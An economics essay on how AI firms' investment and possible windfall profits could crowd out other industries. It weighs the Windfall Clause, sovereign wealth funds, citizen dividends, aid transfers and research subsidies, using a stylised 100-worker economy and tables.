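Much of what has happened in the United States results from AI companies' spending, not their profits. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology companies for the first time invested more than they earned from their operations, according to *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics. The five largest owners of data centers invested about $380 billion in 2025. A study by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, summarized in Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, puts the figure for 2027 at $1.09 trillion, about 19% of all US private fixed investment.

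Slok calculates that AI investment is growing by about 0.85% of GDP a year, compared with about 0.5% at the peak of the housing boom, and warns that it could shrink just as fast. If it did, interest rates and electricity prices would probably fall, and builders could return to other projects. Some harm would last, because the country would have fewer homes and factories than if it had built those instead of data centers, and many of the data centers' chips would be obsolete within a few years.

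A short boom would probably cause only a small loss of learning. In the 100-worker economy, three years of windfall would leave productivity a little under 2% lower, and the Dutch bicycle makers would win back their orders. But a bust could also do harm, for example if banks lost money on data centers and stopped lending to other borrowers.

Lasting profits would be a greater threat to other industries, but it is uncertain whether they will come. Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI companies' investment makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises by about 170%. An article in The Irish Times estimates that by 2032 the companies would need yearly revenue of about 6% of American GDP. More than half would only pay for chips that wear out or become obsolete, and the rest would cover other costs and give investors a return. Even revenue on that scale would not strictly be a windfall,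 since companies need it to justify what they are building.

Chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea are already earning very large profits, but these depend on American companies continuing to build data centers. If construction stopped, the two countries could lose much of their windfall within a year or two. Their other manufacturers would find it easier to hire engineers again but would still have to compete with China.

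## What the Windfall Clause would collect and what it would leave unchanged

If AI companies earn lasting windfalls, a Windfall Clause would make them give part of the money away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested such a promise in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and O'Keefe and colleagues worked out how it might operate. An AI company would sign a binding contract while a windfall still looked unlikely. It would pay little or nothing unless its yearly pre-tax profits became very large relative to the world economy. The money would go to a distributor, the other party to the contract, which would pass it on.

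O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to benefit people everywhere but leave open who should receive it. They sketch a fund that makes grants to the most cost-effective welfare projects, a trust with everyone alive as an equal beneficiary, and an "AI for Good Fund" that would use AI to work on the United Nations' development goals.

### How much a firm would owe

The Clause works like an income tax with brackets. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates below only as an illustration. The dollar amounts are based on the IMF's projection of gross world product (GWP) for 2026.

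| Profit as a share of GWP | Profit in 2026 dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

The 1% rate is about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the US corporate tax rate. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so earning more never leaves a firm with less money.

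In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. If ten billion people shared it equally, each would get about $49 that year.

The amount the Windfall Clause would collect depends heavily on how many firms share the profits. Suppose AI profits total 5% of GWP and the firms that earn them are all the same size.

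| Number of firms | Profit of each firm | Total owed in 2026 dollars | Share of all profits owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% of GWP | $1.02 trillion | 16% |
| 2 | 2.5% of GWP | $781 billion | 12% |
| 5 | 1% of GWP | $57 billion | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.5% of GWP | $51 billion | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.1% of GWP | $0 | 0% |

If a court split the single firm into ten and their combined profit stayed the same, payments under the Clause would fall by 95%. Competition would probably lower the total profit too, and customers would keep some of the money the Clause no longer collected. But ten firms can also remain very profitable, for example if each dominates a different industry. Their shareholders would then have as much to spend on haircuts and buildings as the owners of the single firm, and the Clause would hardly reduce that spending.

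The Clause also doesn't adjust for the size of a firm's home economy. A firm in a country that produces 1% of GWP could earn profits equal to a tenth of the country's GDP and still owe nothing, even though a gain of that size could cause Dutch disease if the firm's owners spent it in that country.

O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company above the lowest threshold, Saudi Aramco, which earned about 0.13% of GWP in 2018. Apple was next with about 0.07%, although that figure is profit after tax and the Clause would count profit before tax. At the pace of its latest quarter, NVIDIA would now be well inside the second bracket. It would owe 1% of the $184 billion it earns above the threshold, or about $1.8 billion a year. That is 0.6% of its operating income, and it paid its shareholders 15 times as much in that quarter alone.

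Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet reported pre-tax profits of roughly $120 billion to $160 billion for their 2025 financial years. That puts them close to or slightly above the lowest threshold of $126 billion, and none would have owed more than about $400 million. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing, since their annual profits are far below that threshold.

### Engineers, electricity and the price of AI

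The Clause moves money only after a firm has earned it, so it would do little about the large gains themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it is a poor tool against monopoly pricing. It can recover some of what customers overpaid, but it does nothing for those who didn't buy because the price was too high, such as a company that canceled a research project it couldn't afford to run with AI.

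The Clause would also barely change how many people an AI company hires. Suppose an engineer costs $1 million a year and brings in $3 million, so hiring her raises profit by $2 million. If the company has to give away 20% of that, it still keeps $1.6 million, so it still hires her. The medical scanner company that wanted her loses her with or without the Clause. The same reasoning applies to electricity and most other things an AI company buys and uses within the year.

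Large investments are different, because investors put up the money first and compare the return with what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose they want at least 10% a year, and a new data center would earn 12%. If the Clause takes a fifth of that, they get 9.6%, and the company doesn't build it. Economists disagree about how much higher corporate taxes reduce investment, but O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies in which they did, and expect the Clause to have a similar effect. They count this as a drawback, since a large enough fall in investment could slow growth. But it would help a factory that competes with data centers for loans and electricity.

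The Clause could also add to the pressure on other industries. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a badly designed version might lead firms to keep their profits low by spending on buildings and equipment they don't need. This would add to the pressure because an unnecessary data center needs as many electricians and transformers as a useful one. Their brackets limit this danger because the total payment rises gradually, so a little more profit never triggers a huge bill.

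Timing is a bigger limitation. The American boom has so far put pressure on other industries mostly through data center construction, and the Clause would collect almost nothing from a company that is still borrowing heavily to build.

### Who spends the money

Whether the Clause weakens the spending effect depends on where the distributor spends the money. In the 100-worker economy, spending a windfall of 20 leaves the T-shirt factory with 28 of its 40 workers. Suppose one company earns the whole windfall and owes 16% of it, or 3.2. If the distributor gives that to people abroad, 16.8 remains at home and the factory keeps about 30 workers. If ten companies shared the windfall and owed 0.8% of it, the factory would keep only about 28.

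The distributor could also make things worse for the factory by spending the 3.2 at home on nursing care, a non-traded service. The factory would then have about 27 workers. Shareholders would have spent 40% of that money on T-shirts and other traded goods, many of them imported, whereas the distributor would spend all of it on local workers. Paying the money abroad would avoid this, although the recipient countries would then have foreign income of their own to spend.

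The Clause also doesn't guarantee that anyone replaces lost knowledge. A distributor could pay for research or training in the sectors that have shrunk, but none of the three sketches would require it to. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that distributors could invest in public goods, which people who receive cash are unlikely to fund enough. Knowledge that anyone can use is one such good. But the AI for Good Fund might hire AI researchers and buy computing power. If both were scarce, it would compete with universities for them, as AI companies already do.

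### The side effects its authors considered

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss four unintended consequences: firms may innovate less, investors may prefer firms that haven't signed, signing may attract unwanted attention, and managers who feel they have done something good may behave worse in other ways. None of these is an effect on other industries. Elsewhere they warn that AI could make it harder for poorer countries to industrialize with cheap labor, but that harm would come from automation displacing workers.

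"The Windfall Clause" responds to the concern about innovation mainly by arguing that huge profits are so unlikely that a promise to share them hardly affects what a firm expects to earn. This is convincing for a small firm with a remote chance of a windfall, but less so for investors in start-ups, who often make most of their money from a few enormous successes. The argument also no longer holds once a firm reaches the third bracket, where it gives up a fifth of every additional dollar.

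They also argue that firms will sign only if signing is in their interest. But a promise that made sense when a firm signed it can still discourage a useful project twenty years later. Their remaining replies are that the top rate leaves firms half of any additional profit, that some innovation harms other people, and that once a windfall exists, sharing the gains may matter more than increasing them. The last is a value judgment that someone who cares mainly about long-run growth may reject.

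They take the second problem more seriously. If two AI companies are equally promising and only one has signed the Clause, investors should prefer the one that hasn't. The company that cares less about sharing its gains would then find it easier to raise money. O’Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could pay the distributor in shares and give new investors a prior claim on profits. But if new investors lose nothing, the distributor or the older shareholders must bear the cost. A company that kept raising money on such terms could leave the distributor with very little. O’Keefe and colleagues concede that the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

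For other industries, it makes little difference which AI company gets the investment. A data center owned by a company that hasn't signed the Windfall Clause uses the same electricity, and the distributor of windfall money gets nothing from it.

### Too late and too weak?

In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, published by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the Clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated, and that a company with profits above 1% of gross world product might be powerful enough to overturn the promise, get around it or ignore it. They would rather spread the benefits of AI earlier, for example by pooling computing power across countries, training more people and supporting AI systems that anyone can use.

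They also doubt that governments would let one company grow so large. The revenue of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, peaked at about 0.4% of world output in the 1970s, and the authorities later broke it up. If governments did the same to an AI company before it reached the third bracket, the Clause would never collect much.

O'Keefe and colleagues would agree with part of this, since they say the Clause is suited only to extreme profits and that other problems need other policies. They also intend the small payments in the second bracket to get firms and distributors used to the arrangement before the sums become large. CIP accepts that redistribution may still be necessary. So the objection is a good reason not to rely on the Clause alone, but a weaker reason to reject it. The delay is serious for the problem of lost learning, though, because a ten-year boom could close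 the Dutch bicycle industry for good before any AI company owed more than 1% of its profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues also consider how a company might try to avoid paying. It could move profits to a subsidiary, but the contract could cover the whole group. It could pay everything out to shareholders first, but American law generally requires a company to take account of its debts before it pays dividends. It could sell its AI business to a company that hasn't signed, but the proceeds would count as profit. Researchers who leave to start a new company are a harder case, because the old company's promise doesn't bind them, and in AI the people may be worth more than anything the old company could sell.

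The hardest problem is enforcing the clause against a company that can influence the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor shares in the company, making the company pay the distributor's lawyers, and letting the distributor use any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would help in an ordinary lawsuit but would do less against a company that could bribe judges or threaten lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that no contract can secure the rule of law by itself.

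### Would firms sign?

The Clause looks cheap to a company that is unlikely ever to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onward. Discounting by 10% a year, they put the expected cost of the promise at about $650 million. They multiply each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay; dividing by 1.1, the usual method, gives about $1.1 billion. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million that year.

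Their legal argument also rests mainly on this low expected cost. Directors have a duty to shareholders, and a gift of $488 billion would be hard to defend if judges looked only at the year of payment. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should instead consider what the promise was expected to cost when the directors made it, as courts do with stock options that later turn out to be worth billions. They also think that under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders would usually have to sue within three years of signing.

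The expected cost of signing rises quickly as a windfall gets closer. If the same company had a 50% chance of owing $488 billion a year, starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $1 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want firms to sign soon. They also note that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it doesn't expect a windfall in the near future. The companies most willing to sign may therefore be the least likely ever to pay. NVIDIA has more reason to hesitate now than in 2020, when its profits were a tiny fraction of today's.

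A company that signs the Clause might gain goodwill among customers, face less pressure for higher taxes or nationalization, and find it easier to hire. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. The difference may have other causes, since the two groups of firms probably do different work. But if signing did make an AI company more attractive to idealistic researchers, it could draw more of them out of universities, which would make one form of crowding out slightly worse.

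Safety might give firms another reason to join. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack, 2021) adds the Clause to a model in which competing firms are tempted to deploy AI before it is safe. In this model, firms benefit from joining in a wide range of situations, and more often when the competition is more dangerous. They rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are.

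For example, suppose two equally good companies compete for a prize of 100 and take risks that create a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each can expect to earn 30, which is half of 60% of 100. If both promise to give away 16% of the prize, winning is worth less, so they might take more care. If that lowers the chance of disaster to 20%, each can expect to earn 33.6, which is half of 80% of 84. If there were no danger of disaster, the promise would lower each company's expected earnings from 50 to 42.

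The result therefore depends on whether companies believe that their competition is dangerous and that the Clause would make it safer. A company also has less reason to join if it expects its rivals to stay out. If the Clause did make companies compete less fiercely, they might hire fewer engineers to duplicate each other's work and build fewer data centers in a hurry. This is probably the main way the Clause could help other industries before any company makes a payment under it.

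No AI company appears to have signed the Clause. The closest precedent was OpenAI's limit on investors' returns. In 2019 it limited its first outside investors to 100 times what they had put in, and promised any profit above its investors' limits to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI dropped the limits when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

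That stake could be worth far more than payments under the Clause. If OpenAI earned 0.5% of GWP in a year, it would owe 0.8% of its profit under the illustrative brackets. A foundation that still held 26% of the shares would have a claim to about a quarter of the after-tax profit. But the foundation receives money only when the company pays dividends or it sells shares, and like any other distributor, it can spend that money without supporting the sectors that lost workers to AI.

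## How dividends, funds, transfers and research subsidies would change the outcome

The Windfall Clause sets how much a company gives away but not how the money is used, which often matters more to other industries than the amount. A government with a share of AI profits could pay every citizen a dividend, save the money abroad, send it to poorer countries or fund research. All of these would change what people spend, but few would do much to reduce AI companies' use of engineers and electricity, and only some would help anyone learn.

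### Dividends for everyone

If the owners of AI companies in the 100-worker economy spend 8 of their windfall of 20 and put the rest into foreign shares, the T-shirt factory keeps about 35 of its 40 workers. If the government instead taxes away the windfall and divides it equally, and people spend 18 of the 20, the factory keeps about 29. Rich people generally save more of an extra dollar than other people do, so sharing a windfall tends to increase the spending effect.

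Government spending could draw more workers out of the factory than a dividend would. Van der Ploeg notes that paying out more of a windfall as citizen dividends raises private consumption and lowers public consumption. Governments mostly buy local work, such as nursing and road repairs. If the government spent the whole 20 on that work, 20 people would leave the factory, compared with 11 under the dividend. The effect also depends on what the owners buy. If they bought only local services, such as private chefs and home renovations, spending 54% of their gain would draw as many workers out of the factory as the dividend does.

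The case for paying a dividend anyway is that money does more good for people who have less of it. In the example, the dividend moves six more workers out of the factory, so each year of payments lowers all later income by 0.3%. At a discount rate of 5%, that is equivalent to losing 10 today, half of what the dividend pays out. By a common rule of thumb, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The dividend therefore does more good than harm if the shareholders are more than twice as rich as the average person, and most large owners of AI companies are far richer than that. The example probably also overstates the harm, because it assumes that the owners never spend what they save.

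The spending effect is also weaker if people have lost their jobs to AI. A clerk who used to spend $3,000 a month and now lives on a $2,000 dividend spends less than before. The dividend keeps her barber from losing a customer, but he doesn't need to hire anyone from a factory.

Like the Clause, a dividend would hardly change how many engineers AI companies hire.

### Saving the windfall abroad

If the 100-worker economy saves half of its windfall of 20 abroad, people spend only 10. The factory then keeps 34 workers instead of 28, and growth falls to 1.7% instead of 1.4%. Countries with natural resources have usually saved less than half. Van der Ploeg cites a 2010 study of 135 countries by Harding and Venables, which found that countries saved about 30% of a resource windfall. At that rate, the factory would keep about 32 workers.

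Households can undo some of the government's saving by borrowing. In the model in *Harnessing Windfall Revenues* (van der Ploeg and Venables, 2010), people who can borrow may spend too much as soon as they hear of a windfall, however careful the government is. One remedy in the model is a subsidy for people who hold on to their assets.

Norway, the best-known saver, puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. Since 2001, a rule has limited what the government can spend from the fund to its expected real return, which the government first set at 4% of the fund's value and now sets at about 3%. At the end of June 2026, the fund was worth about $2.4 trillion after subtracting its liabilities (Ergocun 2026, *Norway wealth fund assets reach $2.6T in H1 of 2026*).

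Even a country that saves this much spends a lot. The IMF (2025) puts the fund's value in 2024 at about 490% of mainland GDP, which excludes oil and gas production. *The Revised National Budget* (Norwegian Government, 2026) plans to spend only 2.7% of the fund this year, but that is 12.6% of mainland GDP. In the original budget proposal, *Fiscal policy in 2026* (Norwegian Government, 2025), money from the fund covered more than a quarter of all expenditure. Spending 12.6 in the 100-worker economy would leave about 32 people in the factory.

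Saving can therefore postpone lost learning without preventing it. Suppose the 100-worker economy receives a windfall worth 20% of labor income for ten years. If people spend it all as it arrives, productivity ends up about 6% lower, as in the earlier example. If the government saves it all at a real return of 3% and spends only the return, productivity is less than 1% lower after ten years. But the fund keeps paying for haircuts after the windfall ends. The loss reaches 6% after about 60 years and eventually 9%, because the fund's return exceeds the economy's 2% annual growth. Saving also lets people spend more in total and gives them decades to find other ways of learning.

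Saving does much more good if an industry that leaves can't easily come back. In the bicycle example, Dutch firms had a 10% cost advantage and lost their orders because the boom raised wages by 20%. If the country spent only the return on its fund, wages might rise by 5% or 6%. Dutch bicycles would still be cheaper than Danish ones, so the industry would survive the boom.

Another weakness of Norway's rule is that 3% of the fund is more money when share prices rise, which may be just when the economy is already busy. The IMF wants Norway to deal better with spending that grows over time and reinforces booms. Ergocun reports that 72% of the fund is in shares. A boom in AI shares would therefore also let Norwegians spend more. A country that exports AI would do better to hold assets that don't rise and fall with AI, or it could lose its export income and its savings in the same crash.

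### How money leaked out before Norway could save it

The Norwegian government meant to collect all of the oil rent, but *The Long Norwegian Boom* (Mork, 2022) estimates that about half of it went to private firms and households between 2000 and 2019.

For example, suppose an oil company sells oil for 100 and has costs of 40, and the government collects the whole profit of 60. Then the company's orders push up Norwegian suppliers' wages and prices, and its costs rise to 70. The government now collects only 30. The other 30 goes to welders, engineers and shipyard owners, who spend much of it in Norway.

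Mork compares mainland Norway with Sweden. Labor productivity grew at about the same pace in both, but Norwegian hourly wages rose from 88% of Swedish wages in 1993 to 110% in 2009–10. Part of this rise came from the exchange rate, but wages rose by more than the difference in consumer prices can explain. Mork concludes that Norway had a real appreciation despite its fund and will find it hard to bring wages back down once the boom ends. A comparison with one country can't rule out every other cause, though Mork finds a similar pattern when he compares Norway with the Netherlands or a group of European countries.

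Mork's evidence concerns prices and wages, so it doesn't show that Norwegians learned less. Norwegian suppliers may have learned a lot from the same orders that raised their prices, as Bjørnland and colleagues argue. The adjustment that worries Mork may also have begun. Blöchliger reports for the OECD that exports of manufactured goods and services unrelated to oil were gaining momentum before the conflict in the Middle East raised oil revenue again.

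A fund could miss more of the windfall from AI, because AI companies buy chips, engineers' labor, construction and electricity, and the sellers of all of these can raise their prices when supply is short. A fund that taxed only the profits of OpenAI or Anthropic would miss the money they pay to NVIDIA, and a Korean fund that taxed only Samsung's profits would miss its chip engineers' bonuses. Governments can recover some of this through ordinary taxes on wages and suppliers' profits.

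### Why a poor country should spend more early

The usual advice to countries with a temporary windfall is to spread the benefit over all future years. Economists call this the permanent income rule:

Extra spending each year = r × V

V is what the windfall is worth today, and r is the interest rate. At 3%, ten yearly payments of 20 are worth about 171, so the country can spend an extra 5.1 every year forever. It saves the rest while the windfall lasts and spends the interest afterwards.

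Van der Ploeg and Venables argue that this is bad advice for a poor country that is short of capital. Such a country may pay 10% interest on its debts while a foreign fund earns 3%, so it would gain more by repaying debt than by putting money in the fund. Building a road or power line at home may bring even more, because it also makes private investment more worthwhile. The government could also use the windfall to lower any taxes that discourage work and investment.

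Spending more of the windfall now is also fairer between generations if the country is growing quickly, because its grandchildren will be much richer than people are today. Spreading the windfall evenly would transfer money from poorer generations to richer ones. Many of today's households also can't borrow against their future income. In the model, the best plan is therefore to let people spend more now and to invest most of the savings at home. The country builds up a foreign fund only if the windfall is large relative to its debt.

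The model has only one sector, however, so it leaves out Dutch disease and shortages of workers such as builders and teachers. Van der Ploeg therefore suggests keeping some of the money abroad until the country can use it well. He also warns that a government that expects to lose the next election may prefer to build a stadium of limited use in its own region than to leave a fund that its rivals could spend.

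### Who could save an AI windfall?

A country can save abroad only if another country borrows from it or sells it assets, so the world as a whole can't save this way. Suppose the first of the two 100-worker countries earns 20 by selling AI services to the second, then lends 10 of it back. The first country's factory keeps 34 workers instead of 28. But people in the second country spend the 10 they borrowed, so their factory has 46 workers instead of 52. The two countries have 80 factory workers in total with or without the loan, so the loan just moves learning from the second country to the first.

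If people everywhere spent less and saved more, they could still help research by bringing down interest rates. But AI companies could borrow the extra savings to build more data centers, and then other borrowers would gain little.

Ignazio Angeloni, writing for IEP@BU, thinks governments can't save the AI windfall because the "sovereign wealth fund route is unavailable". Dutch gas revenue went largely to the state, which could set it aside, but today's AI gains go to a few people whose shares are not yet listed on a stock exchange.

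This is a good objection to copying Norway in the United States, but it is too strong as a general rule. NVIDIA, Samsung and TSMC have listed shares and large taxable profits. Anthropic, which Angeloni values at $2 trillion, is preparing to list its shares. A government could also take new shares instead of cash. A 5% stake in a $2 trillion company would be worth about $100 billion, though it would bring in no money until the company paid dividends or the government sold shares. If the government then sold the shares to foreigners and invested the proceeds abroad, it would have something close to Norway's fund.

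If Angeloni is right that AI gains add little to demand, the owners are already doing much of the saving that a fund would do. A fund would then do little to help other industries, although citizens might still want one to own part of the gains. If the government instead taxed the owners' gains and spent the money, the spending effect would be larger.

A public fund can make things worse for other industries if it buys newly issued shares in AI companies. The companies get more money for data centers and engineers, so other employers face more competition for builders and electricity. Buying existing shares mostly changes who owns them.

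### Sending the money to other countries

A transfer of 20 a year affects another 100-worker economy as its own oil would, so 12 people there leave the factory. The country that sends the money keeps all 40 of its factory workers because nobody there spends the windfall. Giving the windfall away therefore moves Dutch disease to the recipient, where people may have more to learn from factory work.

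The best-known study of this effect, Rajan and Subramanian's *Aid, Dutch Disease, and Manufacturing Growth* (2009), concerns foreign aid. It compares industries within the same country instead of whole countries. Suppose shoe factories export much of what they make and cement works don't. A war or drought would probably slow both. If shoe factories do worse than cement works mainly in countries that receive a lot of aid, the likely cause is something that hurts exporters in particular, such as a higher real exchange rate.

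The main sample covers up to 28 industries in 32 poor or aid-receiving countries in the 1980s. For every extra 1% of GDP in aid, industries that typically export a lot grew about 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the others. For textiles, clothing, leather and footwear, the gap was about 1 point. These are large effects, since the average industry grew by only 1.8% a year and the average country received aid worth 5.3% of GDP. The estimates for 15 countries in the 1990s were slightly larger.

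Donors might have given more to countries whose exporters were already struggling. To check this, Rajan and Subramanian predicted each country's aid from its ties to donors, such as a shared language or colonial history, and the estimated effect of aid became larger. They found that countries with more aid had more overvalued exchange rates, and that most of the effect disappeared once they controlled for overvaluation. Aid therefore seems to hurt exporters mainly through the exchange rate, as in models of Dutch disease.

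David Roodman points out in the Center for Global Development's *Does Aid Cause Dutch Disease?* (2009) that the study can only compare industries, so aid might have helped all of them but helped exporters less. In *Arvind Subramanian replies to his (and our) critics*, Subramanian accepts that this is possible in theory but says the data don't show aid raising growth in every sector. He adds that countries have historically relied on exports to drive growth.

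Owen Barder argues in *Aid, income and dutch disease* that the harm would be small even if the estimates were right. In his example, a country receives aid worth 5% of GDP and its exporters produce 10% of GDP. If exporters grow 2.5 points more slowly, GDP grows 0.25 points more slowly. By his calculation, the yearly loss matches the yearly aid after about 20 years, and the country is worse off overall after 40. He assumes the loss grows by the same amount every year. If exporters instead fall 2.5% further behind each year, the country is worse off overall after about 64 years.

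Barder adds that 0.05 percentage points of extra growth in the rest of the economy would cancel the loss, but on his own figures it would take almost 0.3. He also leaves out the learning that exporters pass on to others, and losing that learning is the main worry here. But he counts everything the exporters no longer make as lost, although their former workers would make something else. So the study by Rajan and Subramanian is fairly good evidence that transfers can shrink exporting industries relative to others, but neither side shows how much learning the recipients lose.

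Payments from an AI windfall could be as large as past aid. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, everyone in the world would get about $49 a year from one company. In a country where people earn $1,000 a year, that is almost 5% of income, close to the average for aid in Rajan and Subramanian's sample. By their estimate, exporting industries would grow about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than others. Most people at that income should still accept the money, but donors could choose a form of help that harms exporters less.

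Aid that pays for imports can avoid the spending effect. If donors send medicines that people couldn't have afforded, nobody has to leave a factory job to make them. But if people would have bought the medicines anyway, they can spend the money they save on local services such as haircuts, and the spending effect returns. Rajan and Subramanian note that hiring people whose skills aren't scarce also puts less pressure on wages.

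Donors can also help the recipients produce more. If better roads and electricity made T-shirt workers 30% more productive, about 31 of them could make as many T-shirts as 40 did before, even with a transfer of 20 a year. AI companies could give clinics, schools and small firms free access to their systems. This access is an import and may also raise productivity, though it won't help much where people lack electricity or good internet.

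### Paying for learning directly

Dividends, funds and transfers change who has money. If other industries shrink too much because nobody pays them for the knowledge they spread, the most direct remedy is to pay them for spreading it.

In the 100-worker economy, a subsidy of half a T-shirt for every T-shirt made would keep all 40 people in the factory despite a windfall of 20 T-shirts. The subsidy would cost 20 T-shirts, as much as the windfall, but most people would get the money back through higher wages. People would have 60 haircuts and 60 T-shirts instead of 72 haircuts and 48 T-shirts. They value that combination about 2% less, but growth would stay at 2.0% instead of falling to 1.4%, so after a little over three years they would be better off than without the subsidy.

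The result is this favorable only because the whole economy learns from every T-shirt maker in the example. Real governments have to guess which firms others learn from. Angeloni recalls that the Netherlands subsidized its other industries during the gas boom, as Britain did before Margaret Thatcher. Such subsidies can easily go to factories that stopped improving long ago, since those may need the money most and employ many voters. Support for training or research addresses the problem more directly, because a firm has to do some of either to receive the money.

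Tariffs are a poorer substitute. Angeloni thinks that protecting manufacturing is probably desirable but finds that the Trump administration's tariffs have little to do with a rational plan for it. A tariff on imported T-shirts lets a domestic T-shirt factory charge more at home but doesn't help it export. A tariff on electronic parts makes it harder for a medical scanner company to compete abroad, even though a government may want to keep that kind of company.

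When researchers are scarce, a research subsidy can raise their pay without producing more research. Suppose the government pays a fifth of the salary of every programmer at the scanner company. The company offers more, AI companies raise their offers too, and the same ten programmers do the same work for higher pay. To get more research, the country needs more people who can do it. Paying university teachers enough to stay may do more good than a general subsidy, because each teacher who stays can train several new researchers. But training takes years, so a government that waits until the boom peaks may get its new researchers only after the boom has ended.

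The results of public research are also easier to share. A government can require the scientists it funds to publish, whereas a subsidized company may keep its results secret or patent them.

Researchers outside AI increasingly need computing power too. If all the available chips are busy, a grant to rent some of them raises the price for everyone else. The grant may still be worthwhile if it moves some computing time from training another chatbot to studying proteins. A government could also let data centers connect to a crowded power grid on condition that they sell, say, 2% of their computing time to universities at cost. Unlike a dividend or a foreign fund, this condition would directly change how the AI sector uses scarce inputs.

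From the late 1970s, Norway tried something similar with foreign oil companies, making agreements under which they did research in Norway, often with local universities and institutes. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate because the government decided who got drilling licenses. Mork describes the wider aim as a balance between using foreign companies' know-how and passing it on to Norwegians. Nobody can say exactly how much the agreements added, since the companies would have done some local research anyway and Norway already had skilled shipbuilders.

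AI companies may be harder to bargain with than oil companies. An oil company has to drill where the oil is, but an AI company that dislikes one country's terms can often build its data center in another. Countries have the most bargaining power when they offer something hard to find elsewhere, such as ample electricity, chip factories or many good researchers. A country that offers only land and a tax break will probably get a data center that employs very few local people.

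### What companies and governments have proposed

Recent proposals mostly address lost jobs and inequality. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* (2026) reports that Anthropic has published an economic policy framework for three levels of unemployment and pledged $350 million for research and reskilling. Reskilling could help workers displaced by automation, and some of the research might benefit other industries, but the whole pledge is less than 0.1% of what the five largest owners of data centers invested in 2025.

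The Windfall Trust, which studies how to share gains from AI, held a workshop in Washington with more than 40 experts on economics, technology and public policy. They discussed a scenario for 2030 in which growth has almost doubled but underemployment has risen from 8% to 14%. The scenario includes a basic income, taxes on AI companies and sovereign wealth funds as possible responses. Participants expected that reskilling would not be enough.

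South Korea's prime minister has gone further in linking dividends to AI profits, proposing to tie a basic income to a tax on AI wealth, according to the same brief. The sums could be large. Chips made up over 41% of the country's exports in the first 20 days of June, up from 18% a year earlier, while car exports were flat or falling (Asia Times, 2026).

South Koreans currently save much of this income abroad. A basic income would shift some of it to spending at home and probably raise demand for local services. If the government collected 2% of GDP that people would otherwise have saved abroad, and paid it out to people who spent it all, about one worker in the 100-worker economy would leave the factory. That seems a small loss of factory work in return for sharing the gains widely, though a much larger basic income could hurt carmakers and steelmakers that already struggle to compete.

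South Korea is also subsidizing the boom itself, with AI incentives that Asia Times puts at more than $102 billion. These could help Korean firms learn, but they could also help chip makers hire engineers away from other exporters. Spending part of the money on training more engineers would ease that competition, and other industries could hire them if the chip boom ended.

The table assumes that a moderate tax on AI profits pays for each scheme.

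| Scheme | Spending effect | AI sector's demand for inputs | Learning and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dividends | Larger if shareholders would have saved the money | Hardly changes | Little direct help |
| More public services | Largest, because most of the money buys local work | Hardly changes | Helps if the services include teaching or research |
| A fund that invests abroad | Smaller at first, but lasts longer | Hardly changes | Postpones losses and may save industries that couldn't return |
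| A fund that buys new shares in AI companies at home | Grows if the companies build more at home | Grows | More learning in AI, perhaps less elsewhere |
| Cash for poorer countries | Moves to the recipients | Hardly changes | Recipients' exporters may learn less |
| Equipment, medicines or AI services for poorer countries | Small if people couldn't have bought them anyway | Grows if AI companies need more chips and power | Can raise recipients' productivity |
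| Subsidies to other industries | Fewer workers leave for local services | Falls slightly if wages rise | Helps if those industries teach others |
| Public research and training | Some, because teachers and researchers spend their pay at home | Hardly changes, but hiring gets harder until more people finish training | Direct help, often after several years |
| Computing time reserved for researchers | Hardly any | Moves some chips and power to other fields | Helps research outside AI |
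| Agreements to do research locally | Hardly any | May raise demand for local researchers | Helps if local firms and universities take part |
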